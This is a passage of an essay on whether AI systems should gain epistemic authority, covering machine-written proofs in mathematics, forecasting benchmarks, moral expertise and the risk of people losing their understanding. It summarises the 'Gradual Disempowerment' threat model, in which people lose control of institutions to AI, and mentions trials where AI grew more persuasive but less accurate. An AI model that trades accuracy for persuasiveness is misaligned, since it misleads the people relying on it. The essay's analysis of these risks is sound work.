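The October release amazed many mathematicians. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that the Riemann result would have earned a human "an instant Fields Medal", the best-known prize in mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer recognised one of his own techniques in the solutions to two problems that had seemed unrelated. His reaction is a small piece of evidence that experts can sometimes follow a machine's reasoning and learn from it.

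Other mathematicians could not follow the manuscripts at all. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that one mathematician tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. The Association for Human Mathematics, founded in September, asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

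DeMillo and Lipton (2026) call the release industrial pollution in *The Industrialization of Noise*. They have argued since 1979 that a theorem becomes accepted knowledge only after people have read, criticised and generalised it, and absorbed it into their own work. This takes attention, which is limited, so large numbers of unread proofs make the good ones harder to find. Lean weakens their argument about truth, because a computer can check a formalised proof with little human attention. But this check does little to help a mathematician who wants to use an idea from the proof elsewhere.

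Mathematicians have begun to make sense of machine discoveries themselves by organising seminars on individual results, writing explanations and looking for generalisations. Nine had already verified and explained an OpenAI result from May, which disproved a conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Explaining such discoveries may become a large part of mathematicians' job, though people take much longer to write an explanation than a model takes to produce the next proof.

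AI companies can also withhold a proof. In late October OpenAI said that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically sound. It kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists checked it. Until the proof is released, everyone else has to take the company's word for the model's result.

The competition may also discourage people from sharing ideas. In a comment from September that Willison (2026) reposted, Tao warned that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can set off a massive AI effort to solve it first. He fears that researchers will stop telling one another about promising directions. They would be keeping quiet because a machine might use what they shared, whereas people stopped posting on Stack Overflow because a machine could answer their questions.

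### Forecasting

People can also check forecasts, but only once the outcome is known. Researchers usually grade them with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave an 80% chance to an event that happened scores 0.04.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares language models with superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. In October 2025 the superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.081, adjusted for question difficulty, and the best model had 0.101 (lower is better). Models had already overtaken the general public. If they kept improving at the same rate, they would match the superforecasters around November 2026, with the institute's estimates ranging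 from December 2025 to January 2028. Several generations of models have appeared since then, so the gap has probably narrowed and may have closed.

Even a real lead takes time to establish. Suppose a machine scores 0.02 better than the best human forecasters on average, and the difference typically varies by 0.15 from question to question. People would need more than 200 settled questions to be confident that the lead was not luck. A tournament can settle that many within months if they are about prices or opinion polls, but it could take generations if they are about wars between major powers.

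People may learn very little from a good forecast. A minister can't tell from a probability of 70% why a ceasefire might fail, and any reasons the model gives may not be the ones that produced the number. The minister must also decide what to do and defend the decision to people who may not trust the forecast.

### How the fields compare

| Field | How people check a machine's answer | Whether they learn the reasons | What human experts still do |
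|---|---|---|---|
| Chess and Go | Play the position out | Sometimes | Compete, teach and comment |
| Mathematics with a Lean proof | A computer checks the steps, and people check the statement | Only if somebody works out an explanation | Choose problems and explain results |
| Mathematics without a Lean proof | Experts read the manuscript | Often, if they can follow it | Also judge whether the result is right |
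| Forecasting | Wait, then score many forecasts | Rarely | Decide how to act on the forecast |

Easy checks help machines gain authority and help people catch the machines' mistakes. But a result can be easy to check and still hard to understand. A chess player who doubts a program's choice can try another move and see how the program replies, which teaches her something about the position. A mathematician, however, can use Lean to confirm that a step is valid without learning why anyone would have thought of it.

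### History, politics and morals

Historical explanations are harder to test. Suppose a machine concludes that a changing climate did more than invasions to bring down the western Roman Empire. Archaeologists could check pollen and tree rings for signs that harvests failed in certain provinces before the invaders came. Historians could also keep newly discovered documents from the machine and see whether it predicts the contents better than they do. But the importance of each cause depends on what would have happened without it, and no document can record that.

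Political questions mix facts with values. A machine might reliably predict that a higher minimum wage would raise the pay of 500,000 people and put 20,000 others out of work, but that would not settle whether the government should raise it. Even if the machine also judged the trade-off well, it would not follow that anyone had to obey it. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of assuming that knowing better than others gives a person the right to rule them.

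There is no agreed test of who knows more about morality. *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) asked Americans to rate advice from GPT-4o and from a philosopher who writes a *New York Times* column on ethics. Participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy and correct. The ratings show that people may accept a machine as a moral expert, but they don't measure whether it has that expertise.

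Some philosophers doubt that people should defer on moral questions even to a reliable person. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills describes Eleanor, who believes that eating meat is wrong only because a trustworthy friend told her so. Her belief may be true and may even be knowledge, but she can't explain it or work out whether it also rules out leather shoes. Hills argues that acting well includes acting for reasons one understands. But many people ask others for moral advice, and a machine that laid out the considerations on each side could increase their understanding.

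Without a good test of whether a machine is better than people on questions of history or morals, people may judge it by how convincing it is. Persuasiveness is a poor guide to accuracy, since AI systems in persuasion trials became less accurate under the settings that made them more persuasive. A machine could therefore gain authority on these questions without being better than people, or be much better and gain none because it couldn't prove it.

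### Culture that no longer depends on people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their institutions even if no machine rebels or deceives them. Institutions serve people partly because they depend on human participation. States need taxpayers and soldiers, companies need workers and customers, and culture needs people to create, share and absorb ideas.

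Ideas have depended on people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined everyone who held it would tend to disappear for lack of believers. If AI systems write, select and read much of what circulates, ideas could spread among them without benefiting people. Culture would also change faster, leaving people less time to notice a harmful idea and develop resistance to it. Companies that profited from these changes could use their money and their influence on opinion to stop governments from reversing them.

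The limit on harmful beliefs has never been very strict. Destructive ideologies have lasted for generations because they ruined people other than their believers. The argument also depends on the premise that institutions serve people fairly well now, and someone who disagrees will think there is less to lose.

Some evidence supports parts of this process. Machines already write a substantial share of web pages and retrieve those pages to answer questions. But people still choose much of what they read and watch, and they may prefer human performers to better machines, as chess shows. Fans want to watch a person struggle, but that preference probably won't protect human sources of factual information, because a patient who asks about her pills only wants the right answer.

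### A century of progress in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) considers a different danger. If AI compressed a century of scientific, social and political change into about ten years, people would have to judge discoveries and new technologies much faster than before, although they could not think or hold elections much faster.

MacAskill and Moorhouse see four threats to good reasoning. AI could become extraordinarily persuasive. People might react by refusing to listen even to valid arguments. New ideologies could spread very quickly, and a society might ignore a discovery as important as the one that the Earth goes round the Sun. But they also expect AI to check facts and arguments, make forecasts and give wise advice. They think the overall effect will probably be good, partly because users will prefer honest systems.

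Critics of this optimism fear an "epistemic collapse", in which a society loses any shared way of deciding what is true. They argue that the proposed remedies depend on conditions that very fast change would destroy:

- **Fact-checking** works when people agree on what counts as evidence.
- **Forecasting** earns trust through a track record, which takes time to build.
- **Wise advice** helps only people who want it, and someone whose deepest beliefs are under attack may not want a machine's opinion of them.
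- **Users' choices** reward honesty only if users can recognise it, and many may choose a system that comforts them.

The point about forecasting is the most convincing. If developers replace their models every few months, no current model will have a track record on questions that take a year to settle. People would have to trust a new model because its predecessors did well, even if it worked differently from them.

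A total collapse of common belief seems less likely. Large minorities have rejected evolution for more than a century, yet they and their neighbours still agree on most everyday facts. Mathematics in the autumn of 2026 was a small trial of very fast progress. Mathematicians disagreed bitterly about whether the October release was good for their field, but they largely agreed on what would show that a proof was wrong, such as a sign error. Disputes over religion, race or national history have no comparable test.

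### Reasons to expect a better outcome

People could end up much better informed. Most have never had a patient expert who would answer every question about their medicine, their taxes or a proposed law. Conversations with AI have weakened conspiracy beliefs that ordinary corrections hardly affected. If machines become more accurate than human experts, someone in a remote village could get better advice than a president gets today.

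AI can also do the dull work of checking facts. To verify a newspaper's claim, a reader may have to trace it through a press release and several papers to the original data. Few people have the time, so many errors go unnoticed. A machine could trace the claim in minutes and show each step for the reader to inspect.

Mathematicians already use AI to look for errors in proofs. On the day Alpöge announced his proof, another mathematician presented a proposed proof of a broader version of the Riemann hypothesis, reportedly written without AI. Readers soon used AI to find possible problems in it. Liu, who helps develop such tools, reports that one called OSVerify found mistakes in 11 of OpenAI's manuscripts. People can correct a machine more capable than they are if they can understand an error that another machine points out.

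Some human sources will stay in demand because they witnessed events. However well a machine reasons, it cannot replace a woman who saw the police open fire. It can analyse a video of the shooting, but as fake videos become easier to make, a named person who was present and can answer questions may become more valuable. Most people also remain more comfortable with news from journalists than with news from machines, and that preference grew slightly between 2024 and 2026.

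Institutions may also be slow to adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that organisations take far longer to adopt an invention than engineers take to improve it. Factories needed nearly 40 years to gain much from electricity, because their owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work. Courts, hospitals and schools have rules about whose judgement they accept, and they will not rewrite those rules for each new model.

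These are good reasons to doubt that human authority will vanish within a few years, but they are weaker for some roles than for others. The share of people who get information from AI each week more than tripled in two years, so institutions' caution has not slowed access. Witnesses will still supply evidence, but machines may select which witnesses people hear from. A tool that lets readers inspect every step helps only those who use it, and many people don't open the sources available to them.

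### Whether a more accurate source can still be a loss

If machines became more accurate than human sources on nearly every question and people came to rely on them, the change would be a gain in accuracy. A parent whose child recovers because a machine made the right diagnosis has little reason to regret that a doctor did not make it. Any loss would have to come from something else that human sources provided.

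Human authorities helped correct mistakes. Imagine a community that adopts 1,000 new beliefs each year from human sources. If 5% are wrong and people take four years on average to discover each mistake, about 200 false beliefs are in circulation at any time. A machine that is wrong only 1% of the time adds 10 false beliefs a year instead of 50. But if nobody can check it and its mistakes last 40 years, 400 false beliefs will eventually be in circulation, twice as many as with the less accurate human sources. The machine leaves the community with fewer false beliefs only if people or other machines find its mistakes in less than 20 years on average.

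Other machines may find errors much sooner, unless they tend to miss the same ones. Liu describes a mathematical paper that went through 12 rounds of review with leading systems from Anthropic and OpenAI, which found no error. OSVerify, running on an older OpenAI model, then found one because its developers had set up one agent to propose errors and another to test them. Different methods of review are therefore still needed even when the reviewers become more powerful.

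A community could have true beliefs and a reliable way to correct errors, yet still lose its understanding of why those beliefs are true. Machines might prevent this by teaching as well as answering questions. Go players, for example, play better than they did before 2016 and may also understand the game better. But people learn a subject partly by trying to solve its problems, and they may not make the effort if a solution is always available.

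People can keep their autonomy without understanding the expert advice they rely on. A patient who doesn't understand her treatment can still change doctors, and her country can revoke a bad doctor's license. She would lose that freedom if every available adviser were a copy of one system. The country would lose its autonomy if nobody were left who could run its hospitals without that system, even if the system had never made a mistake. The loss would become obvious only when the system's owner raised the price or changed the system's answers.

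Machines can take over four roles, which carry different risks. If machines only give people access to information, human experts can still challenge it. If machines also write the information, one mistake can appear on many pages and look well confirmed. Machines that discover things add to what people know, if someone can test the results. Settling disputes is the most dangerous role to give up entirely, because that is how a community learns that its sources were wrong.

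*The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* proposes that people should keep up their intellectual traditions even if progress no longer depends on them. Under what it calls "intergenerational epistemic stewardship", each generation would preserve the ability to take part in mathematics for the next, which might want or need it. The US Federal Aviation Administration took a similar approach in 2013, when it encouraged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often because long use of the autopilot could leave them unready to take over.

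Pilots practise because airlines pay them to, and young mathematicians need a similar reason to spend ten years learning to do what a machine does better. *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, said the October release had upended the work of many early-career researchers and had apparently wiped out whole research programmes. If these researchers leave and nobody replaces them, fewer people each year will be able to tell whether a page of Lean code states the intended theorem.
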